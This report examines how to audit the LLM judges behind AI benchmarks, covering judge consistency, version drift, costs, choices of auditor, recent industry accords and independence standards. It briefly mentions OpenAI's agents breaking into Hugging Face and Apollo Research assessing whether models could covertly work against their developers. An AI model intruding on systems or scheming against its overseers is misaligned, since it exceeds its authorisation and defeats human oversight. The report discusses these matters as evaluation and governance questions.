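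In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how closely the votes of a panel of LLM judges on an item matched the spread of opinion among a large group of people. On three tasks, 32 judges did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise those figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

At $0.001 each, 32 AI verdicts cost about three cents, compared with $15 for three human grades. But if all the AI judges are lenient, their leniency stays in the benchmark score however many questions the operator adds, whereas the errors of randomly chosen people tend to cancel out over many questions.

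In the earlier example of correcting a judge's scores, 200 human grades gave a margin of error of 5.3 points. If a panel raised the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.92 and the specificity from 0.7 to 0.74, which is a generous assumption given Kohli's results, the margin would fall to 5.0 points. Adding another 200 human grades instead would cut it to 3.8.

The panel costs so little that its small gain may be worth the money, but the gains soon level off. There is also a limit on how much human labeling any judge can save. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the human labels needed by more than half.

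A sensible plan is to add one or two judges from other companies and spend the rest of the budget on human graders. The extra judges can show whether a result depends on one company's model, and human grades are most useful where the judges disagree. In Kohli's first task, the panel was right on 91% of unanimous items but only 63% of the others. The auditor can have people grade a larger share of the disputed answers than of the unanimous ones, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

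An auditor who can't afford three graders for all 500 items could have three people grade 150 of them and one person grade the other 350. That takes 800 grades and costs $4,000 instead of $7,500. The 150 items still show how well the graders agree, but nobody will catch a lone grader's mistakes on the other 350.

### How many times to run the judge

Repeated runs can make a verdict more stable, though not necessarily more accurate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median disagreement rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of pairs had a rate above 20%.

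A single vote matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 votes weren't enough to reach 95%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary benchmark. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, used only two small models from one company, and randomized the order of the answers, so some of the changes may come from position bias. The main runs also used the default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Setting it to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

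In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested larger judges at temperature zero. Four judges, each fixed to one version, graded the same answers from ten models ten times. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. The rate was as low as 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and as high as 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari works for Google and ran every judge on Google's cloud, so the differences may partly reflect how that service handles each model. The service may also have returned stored replies to some repeated requests, which would make a judge look steadier than it is.

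The top model stayed the same in every run of every judge. Gemini also put the same models in its top three and top five each time. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on the Arena-Hard benchmark differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Most of the uncertainty about close ranks came from the limited number of questions. With Gemini as judge, Ayyagari couldn't reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions. Removing all the variation between Gemini's runs would not have reduced that number. After a few repeat runs, an operator who wants a more precise ranking should add more questions.

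Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published result. For the benchmark in the first table, five runs would cost $100 with the cheap judge and $1,500 with the expensive one. Eleven runs with the expensive judge would cost $3,300. It is cheaper to run every comparison three times and then repeat only those with split verdicts.

None of this corrects a judge that is consistently wrong. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 judges gave dependable marks from a single run, and the other three needed only two runs. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's marks were further from a trained human marker's than a second human's were, and averaging more runs would have made those marks steadier without correcting the error.

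### A fixed open judge or a stronger commercial one

Anyone can download an open-weight judge, so an operator can keep a copy and use it for years. A commercial judge usually runs only on the computers of its maker or a cloud company, which can change or withdraw it.

Sunkavalli's study was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and methods fixed before any data came in, but it lost one of its 12 judges partway through. Each judge marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. Before they could mark the next set, 1,400 English essays, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 because it was an old model. The other 11 judges finished without it.

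The judges included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how much the average mark (from 0 to 1,000) for the same Brazilian essays changed between the older and newer model in each pair.

| Change of judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
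| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its marks would have dropped by 133 points even if its pupils wrote just as well. The drop would have been hard to detect from the correlation with human marks, which was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges even though the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart. A form of kappa that is partly sensitive to harshness did change in four of the five cases.

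The results show how much an upgrade can alter a judge's scores. They don't prove that companies secretly change a judge while keeping its name, because these were openly released new versions.

Changing the judge's version can also affect the ranking. Ayyagari found that moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about five of the 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study.

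Newer or larger judges aren't reliably more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang found no significant difference in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases in any of nine tests. Among the Qwen3 models, going from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, however, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.9% and the smallest scored 77.9%. Two equally accurate versions may still misjudge different models' answers, so the operator has to test the new one.

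Keeping a copy of an open-weight judge avoids forced upgrades, but the operator may have to accept a weaker judge. Very small models can be much weaker. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) ran four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters on a laptop. On 49 regulatory compliance cases, the models agreed with the reference labels only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Larger open models can be much better, as Qwen3-32B's result in Kohli's study shows, but they need more powerful hardware.

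Open-weight judges aren't necessarily more consistent from one run to the next than commercial ones. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a repeat reliability of 0.954 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.947 for GPT-oss 120B, both open-weight, compared with 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.932 for GPT-5.4, both commercial. An operator who rents an open model from a cloud company gives up some control, because the company can change the software that runs it or stop offering it. However, the operator can move the same model to another provider.

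The operator can choose between an open judge and a commercial one by checking both against the human reference set. If the open judge is about as accurate as the commercial one for each ranked model, it is the better option for a benchmark that will run for years. If the commercial judge catches many more wrong answers, the operator should use it, but also have an open judge grade the same answers as a backup and run the same bias tests on both. If the commercial judge later disappears, the open judge's verdicts will link the old scores to the new ones.

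### A routine for catching changes

The operator first holds constant everything that can affect a verdict: the model version (a dated one where the provider offers it), prompt, rubric, temperature, reasoning limit and parser. The operator also stores every answer, the judge's full reply and the verdict the parser extracted from it.

Yang, Hou and Yang show why the judges' full replies are worth keeping. They had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and one pair's accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their program counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and they didn't store the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replies that became readable later.

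Next, the operator sets aside a fixed set of perhaps 200 human-graded answers, including plenty of wrong and borderline ones. The judge first grades the set five times, with caching turned off, to measure how much its verdicts normally vary. It then grades the set again every month and before each leaderboard update. At $0.015 a verdict, each check costs $3.

Sunkavalli's results suggest how large the set should be. Re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100. Those tests compared numerical marks averaged over three runs. Pass/fail marks carry less information, so a benchmark that uses them will need more answers.

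The operator should decide in advance how many changed verdicts will trigger a re-test. Suppose two runs normally disagree on 4% of verdicts, or eight out of 200. Chance alone would produce 16 or more changes less than one time in a hundred, so 16 is a reasonable threshold. The operator should also check the direction of the changes. If only 12 verdicts change but 11 of them go from fail to pass, the judge has probably become more lenient and needs re-testing.

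The auditor should re-test the judge after events such as a new judge version, a rewritten prompt or rubric, or the arrival of models from a new developer, whatever the constant set shows. This means recalculating the judge's error rates for each ranked model and repeating the bias tests. Any certificate for the judge would need review at the same time.

Before replacing a judge, the operator should have the old and new judges grade the same stored answers while both are available. In Sunkavalli's study, recalibrating each version against 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point drop on average, although a single recalibration could be off by about 13 points. The new judge should then re-grade the stored answers of every model in the ranking, so all the published scores come from the same judge. Re-grading 10,000 single answers would cost $150 even at the higher price.

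## Choosing who does the audit

Any competent team, including the company with the most to gain from a good result, can run the tests described so far if it has the answers, the judge and some human graders. Whoever commissions an audit therefore has to compare the possible auditors, mainly on four criteria.

Incentive is what the auditor stands to gain from one finding rather than another. Expertise covers statistics, the benchmark's subject and the ways AI judges fail. Access means being able to see the stored answers, the exact prompt and model version, and sometimes training records. Accountability means somebody can make the auditor explain or correct its work, or penalise the auditor for doing it badly.

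| Candidate | Incentive | Expertise | Access | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a ranked model | Wants a higher rank | Knows its own model | Its own answers and training records | Customers and investors |
| Judge's maker | Wants the judge to look good, and may have a ranked model | Knows the judge best | The judge's training and update history | Customers and investors |
| Benchmark operator | Wants a trusted benchmark, but chose the judge | Knows the test | All answers, prompts and verdicts | Readers, who can stop using it |
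| Academic group | Wants publishable findings | Strong on methods | Mostly public data | Peer review |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Wants influence and a good name | Strong on AI testing | Whatever the company agrees to | Funders and public opinion |
| Commercial firm | Wants repeat business | Large staff, uneven AI skills | Whatever the contract allows | Contracts and reputation |
| Government institute | Serves public and political aims | Strong on measurement and security | By agreement, or by law where one exists | Ministers and legislators |
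| The public | Ranges from curiosity to rivalry | Varies widely | Released data only | Other people's re-runs |

The candidates with the best access also care most about the result. Outsiders are more impartial but usually have to ask for the evidence.

### Companies with a stake in the result

The developer of a ranked model studies the model's answers more closely than anyone else does. If the judge wrongly fails some of them, the developer will probably notice first and has a strong incentive to complain, but it has no such incentive to report mistakes in its favour.

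A developer can also mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose it tries five reasonable judge prompts, and its lead over a rival varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it publishes only the most favourable result, it will overstate its lead by about 2.3 points on average, even if all five prompts are equally accurate. GPT-5.4 by itself led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional. There is no evidence that OpenAI picked its prompt this way, but readers can't rule it out from the scores alone. An outsider can remove that doubt by committing to a prompt before seeing any scores.

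At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised a system of AI testing in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." She argued that this system biases evaluations and makes their results hard to apply elsewhere.

The judge's maker knows when it last changed the judge and what it trained the judge on, but it also decides how to set up any comparison with rival judges. In Cohere's 2024 test of judge panels, the panel that included its own Command R model beat GPT-4 partly because of GPT-4's prompt. The researchers tried a better prompt and published the result. A team more interested in selling Command R might have skipped that step, and readers could not have known.

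The benchmark operator has every answer, prompt and verdict, so it is the natural choice for routine work such as the monthly check for drift. It also loses readers if its rankings turn out to be wrong. However, the operator chose the judge, so it would be reviewing its own decision, and it may rely on the ranked developers for early access to models. When Artificial Analysis adopted GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge, for example, it gave no figure for the model's agreement with people, which an outside auditor would have had to report.

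All three companies should still test the judge and hand over their results, because nobody else can supply some of the evidence.

### Academic groups and the Auto-Judge resource

Academic researchers developed most of the methods in the earlier sections, and they build careers on finding faults in other people's measurements. They can also test many judges under the same conditions.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared resource of this kind for testing judges that grade retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer with citations. The material comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of research contests that the US standards agency NIST organises.

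Teams first enter their retrieval systems in an ordinary TREC contest, where every system answers the same questions. Researchers who have built a judge then run it on those answers, or submit it as packaged software for the organisers to run. Human assessors grade some of the answers, but the organisers keep those grades secret until the evaluation ends. An online service compares each judge's ranking of the systems with the official ranking and returns only the result.

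Keeping the human grades secret stops researchers from adjusting a judge until it matches them, and stops AI companies from training on them. New contests supply answers from current systems. The organisers can also re-run a packaged judge with a newer language model inside, or add deceptive passages to the documents to test whether they mislead the judge.

The pilot data includes 163 sets of answers from four tasks, about 16,000 answers in total. Farzi and colleagues tried two language models as judges, along with a simple program that scored answers on matching keywords, length and similar features. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0.5 means that about three-quarters of pairs are in the same order.

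| Judge | DRAGUN (credibility of news articles) | RAG (cited answers) | RAGTIME (coverage of key facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

On DRAGUN, the program with no language model ordered the systems better than either AI judge. Without that comparison, an auditor might have thought a tau of 0.432 showed skill. The AI judges beat the program there on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but their scores on it were low everywhere, between 0.21 and 0.47. As on MT-Bench, the judges were weakest at the top of the ranking, which a leaderboard's readers look at first.

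The RAGTIME figures should also be read with caution. An automated grader built on another Llama model produced the official scores for that contest, and RAGTIME is the only one of the three contests where Llama beat Qwen on tau. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the shared model family. An auditor should check how much of a "human" reference set a machine produced, because a judge may score well just by resembling that machine.

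A good result on Auto-Judge doesn't validate a judge for a different benchmark, and academics usually can't examine an operator's own judge unless the operator cooperates. Academic audits can also be slow. Both models in the table were well out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. A large TREC campaign can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Nonprofit evaluators

Nonprofits can specialise in testing AI, and some now work inside the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These arrangements cover the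 risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices, not the judges behind public leaderboards, but they show what access outsiders can get and on what terms.

Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them.

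The best argument for choosing a nonprofit is that one of them, METR, has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in a risk report that the danger of catastrophe from its models automating research was low. METR (2026) reviewed part of the report and found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR then published an updated review reflecting the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

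Unlike academics, an auditor with this kind of access could determine whether a ranked model that scores suspiciously well with a judge was trained on that judge's answers. But a developer might well treat its training data sources as a trade secret and remove them from the published audit.

Redactions have already been extensive in one outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know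 what is missing, but they must still take much of the reasoning on trust.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

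The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but METR works under an agreement with the company and lacks a bank examiner's legal powers. METR's review of the risk report shows that METR will criticise Anthropic, but not what would happen if a criticism put METR's access at risk.

Social ties matter less in an audit of a judge than in a review of catastrophic risk, provided the auditor publishes its data. If METR reported that a judge had passed 70 of 100 bad answers, anyone with the answers and grades could check the count. Readers can't check a broad judgement about risk in the same way.

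### Commercial firms

A large firm can put hundreds of people on a job, hire specialists quickly and accept contractual responsibility for the work. Auditing an AI judge for a hospital network might take dozens of physicians and a project manager, and few nonprofits or university groups could supply them at short notice.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

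Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet.

A month later, Anthropic published criteria under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic financially. It is less clear whether it depends on Anthropic operationally, because so many of its staff use Claude Code. Even without any formal dependence, a harsh report could damage a valuable relationship.

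The same firm would be a better choice for a judge audit if it worked for a buyer, such as the hospital network, and had no significant business with any ranked company. The buyer would still need to check the firm's skills, because a firm that is good at auditing accounts or computer security may never have measured a judge's specificity. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI noted that there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and in which areas.

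### Government institutes

Government institutes don't sell models, and they can work with classified or dangerous material that other auditors can't. They can also agree on common methods across borders, which makes results easier to compare.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the main group doing this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met in Seoul in 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators.

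The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping logs. Comparability depends on the scoring criteria as well as the settings used to run the model. Evaluators who use different judges or rubrics can report different scores for the same answers, as Artificial Analysis and Surge AI could on GDP.pdf.

The Network writes guidance and shares research, but it doesn't audit leaderboards. Its members have small teams with more urgent work, such as testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government may also want its country's companies to rank well, or may change its institute's priorities after an election. An institute is therefore most useful for setting methods and for auditing the few judges whose verdicts affect public safety.

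### The public, working from released data

When an operator releases its questions, answers, judge prompt and verdicts, anyone can look for mistakes, including people the operator would never have hired. Because OpenAI released the original HealthBench, *MeditronFO* was able to re-score a model with Google's Gemma as judge. Roytburg and colleagues re-ran earlier studies of self-preference and traced most of the measured effect to a control the original researchers had overlooked.

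Collecting new human grades costs much more than re-running a judge, which is cheap. If the operator doesn't release its human grades, volunteers can still check whether the judge is consistent and whether another judge disagrees with it, but they will struggle to show which judge is right.

Outsiders also have no obligation to audit a judge. Researchers prefer famous benchmarks, so they may never examine a judge used in a small specialist test. They may also take a legal risk if a company's terms of use forbid the tests they want to run. Speakers at the 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith evaluators from legal action and from losing their accounts. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

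### When the AI industry favours outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, said in a 2025 report that third-party assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it. The report covers safety claims about advanced models and explicitly excludes general performance evaluations, so it doesn't address ordinary leaderboards. But the three functions it describes for an outside assessor apply quite well to auditing AI judges.

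Confirmation means checking the developer's work. For a judge, the auditor would re-run the operator's validation on the same human-graded answers and check whether the results support the operator's claims. Robustness means testing the claim with different methods, so the auditor would draw a new sample, recruit its own graders and perhaps add a second judge. Supplementation means providing skills or staff that the company lacks, such as physicians to grade medical answers. This can improve the evidence, but the check isn't independent if the operator still analyses the grades and writes the conclusion.

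The Forum divides confirmation further into re-running tests, reviewing their design, and reviewing the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. An auditor who only reviewed the design of Yang, Hou and Yang's debate experiment could easily have missed that the program counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A, but one who re-ran the test and read the replies would probably have noticed. The Forum warns that design reviews can't catch errors in how a company carried out a test, and says replication may reveal unrecognised biases in scoring.

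The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, a safeguard is new, or the subject requires rare or classified knowledge. It suggests that a targeted check may be enough for models far from any danger threshold. By the same reasoning, a 15-point lead on a leaderboard may need only a repeat of the operator's validation, while a one-point lead needs new human grades for both models.

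The weakness in the Forum's position is that the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how much to show it. A company that has misjudged a risk may also misjudge the need for a second opinion. A leaderboard operator with a faulty judge would have the same problem, since the judge would have passed the operator's own validation.

### What current rules require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) calls for outside auditors at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The leaders of the six companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). An internal team checks the controls, an independent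 external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls aren't due until January 31, so the auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

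The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is more specific. It is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, companies agree to run their own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The outsiders need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, and the company must give them enough access, information and time. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it makes a genuine search and finds nobody qualified.

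**Neither the accord nor the code sets requirements for the AI judges used in evaluations, and neither covers public leaderboards.** An auditor assessing a company's safeguards would still have good reason to test a judge that decides whether the model's replies are harmful, because a lenient judge could make a weak safeguard look strong. The EU code also expects evaluations to be scientifically valid and reproducible, which is difficult with an unvalidated judge.

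As of early December 2026, no binding rule appears to require anyone to audit the AI judge behind a benchmark. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it has no rules for AI judges. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that marks students' work but not software that marks other models' work.

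Under some official guidance, evaluators should compare an AI judge's verdicts with human ones. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has also published advice on combining fixed rules, AI judges and people when testing a complete AI system. All of this guidance is voluntary, so operators can ignore it without penalty.

### Mandatory auditors or open data

Some people who want to close this gap would make outside audits compulsory. Others would let companies and operators test themselves, as long as they release enough data for anyone to rerun the tests. Most of the public debate is about the safety of AI models, but the reasoning applies to AI judges too.

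One argument for mandatory audits is that a company that expects a bad result can decline an optional one, so the audits that do happen will tend to involve judges that were likely to pass. Internal warnings may not be enough to correct a problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff raised months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks to the public.

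President Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that AI models are complex and hard for outsiders to get into. The Frontier Model Forum argues more carefully that few organisations can do rigorous outside assessments and that there are no technical standards for them to follow. If every benchmark suddenly needed an auditor, many would end up with one that had never tested a judge. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

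Complexity is a weaker argument against auditing judges than against auditing the models they evaluate. An auditor can count how many bad answers a judge passes without understanding the judge's inner workings. This requires the answers, the judge's verdicts and people who can grade the answers.

Releasing the data openly avoids the shortage of auditors and lets rivals check one another. A developer that suspects a judge of favouring a competitor has the motive, skills and money to prove it. But some data can't be released safely. Developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or not, raising scores without improving their models. Medical conversations may identify patients, and tests about weapons may contain dangerous information. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's aims and methods while withholding such sensitive material.

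Auto-Judge offers a compromise for questions that must stay secret for a while. An operator could keep its human grades private, let outsiders submit judges or analysis programs to run against them, and publish the grades when it retires the questions. Until then, outsiders would still have to trust the operator to run their programs honestly.

Cost is another reason against a universal rule. In the earlier budget, human grading and the auditor's time cost $15,500, or $64,250 with physicians as graders. A company that sells rankings or models can afford that, but a university group with a small benchmark might have to shut the benchmark down.

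Compulsory audits make most sense where a wrong score could injure people and the evidence has to stay private, because readers can't protect themselves. For an ordinary leaderboard with releasable data, a duty to publish that data would achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost. But the data should include human grades, and somebody should be assigned to check it. Otherwise an operator can call its benchmark open even though nobody has examined the judge.

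### Matching the auditor to the stakes

France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The same advice helps in choosing an auditor. A mistake wastes an afternoon if the score only helps an engineer pick three models to try, but it could harm patients if a hospital relies on the score to choose a clinical assistant.

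The table below is the author's synthesis. No standard or law prescribes it.

| What depends on the score | No company involved in the judge or benchmark has a ranked model | The judge's maker has a ranked model | One company runs the benchmark, made the judge and has a ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes:** research or an internal shortlist | The operator tests the judge | The operator tests it and adds a second judge from an unranked company | The company tests it and releases the data |
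| **Medium stakes:** a public ranking that affects sales | The operator tests it and releases the data, including human grades | An academic group or nonprofit repeats the validation | An academic group or nonprofit designs the audit and recruits its own graders |
| **High stakes:** medical use, safety decisions or regulation | A nonprofit or commercial firm with subject experts | The same, with no significant business ties to any ranked company | A government institute, or an auditor that a regulator or buyer appoints |

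The row in the table depends on the most serious decision that people are likely to base on the score, even if the operator intended something more modest. The column depends on all the companies involved, and shifts one to the right to allow for preference leakage if there is good reason to think that a ranked model trained on the judge's answers.

Artificial Analysis's version of GDP.pdf belongs in the middle cell because its ranking can affect sales and OpenAI makes both the judge and some of the ranked models. An academic group or nonprofit could repeat the validation of GPT-5.6 Luna without taking over the benchmark. OpenAI's own HealthBench Professional results belong in the right-hand column. As long as they serve as a public comparison, an academic group with physicians to do the grading would be a reasonable auditor. If a health service planned to buy a product based on those scores,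 it should appoint the auditor itself.

Sometimes the right kind of auditor won't be available. A government institute may decline, or every suitable firm may already work for a developer whose models are being ranked. Two less suitable auditors can share the work instead. For example, a university group might draw the sample and analyse the results, while a commercial firm recruits the physicians and never learns which model wrote each answer. Neither could then easily bias the result towards a particular company.

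## Keeping the auditor independent and giving it access

Suppose a leaderboard operator hires a university group to audit its judge. The group finds that the judge passes 40% of the wrong answers from its own developer's model, but only 20% of the wrong answers from a rival's model. The contract lets the operator remove confidential information from the report, and the operator decides that results for individual developers are confidential. The published version gives only the judge's overall rate of agreement with people, which is 84%. That figure is accurate, but readers can't tell from it that the judge favours one company.

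A better contract would have prevented this. The contract should settle, before the work starts, who pays, who may edit or block the report, which ties the auditor must disclose or avoid, and what the auditor may see. The most detailed recent rules and agreements cover the safety of AI companies' models, so they need some changes to fit AI judges.

### Who controls the report

The nonprofit METR reports on Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic can redact these reports but can't hide that it has done so. These terms allow METR to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

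In November, OpenAI agreed to somewhat different terms with Apollo Research, which is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

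That last restriction could easily affect the audit of a judge. For example, an engineer might mention that the parser had counted unreadable replies as failures for two months. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor could report this only if the operator confirmed it or the auditor found it in the logs, so the contract needs to guarantee access to them.

An operator has fewer legitimate secrets than a company training a frontier model, so a judge audit can have stricter terms. The contract can list the details that nobody may remove from the report: the judge's version, the size of the human sample, and the number of right and wrong verdicts on each developer's answers. The operator gets perhaps two weeks to correct facts and point out confidential material before the auditor publishes the report.

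### AEF-1 and the gaps in it

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems or study how to do so. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit evaluator founded the Forum and chairs it. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

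The standard's best-known critic is probably the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. His post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. On December 3, Bak-Coleman published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which goes through the standard's clauses on conflicts of interest.

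**Control of the evaluator (section 2.2).** The company whose system is being evaluated, called the system provider, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that the clause doesn't bar control by a competitor. The example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an outside assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the arrangement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

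The gap matters more for a judge than for a safety test of one company's model. In a ranking, one developer moves up when another moves down, so a competitor has as much interest in the audit as the judge's maker. It is also unclear who the "system provider" would be, since one company may have trained the judge and another written its prompt. A contract can avoid both problems by naming the operator, the judge's maker and every ranked developer, and barring them all from controlling the auditor.

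**A published policy (section 2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. These policies can differ a lot. For example, Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI developers, while METR refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies.

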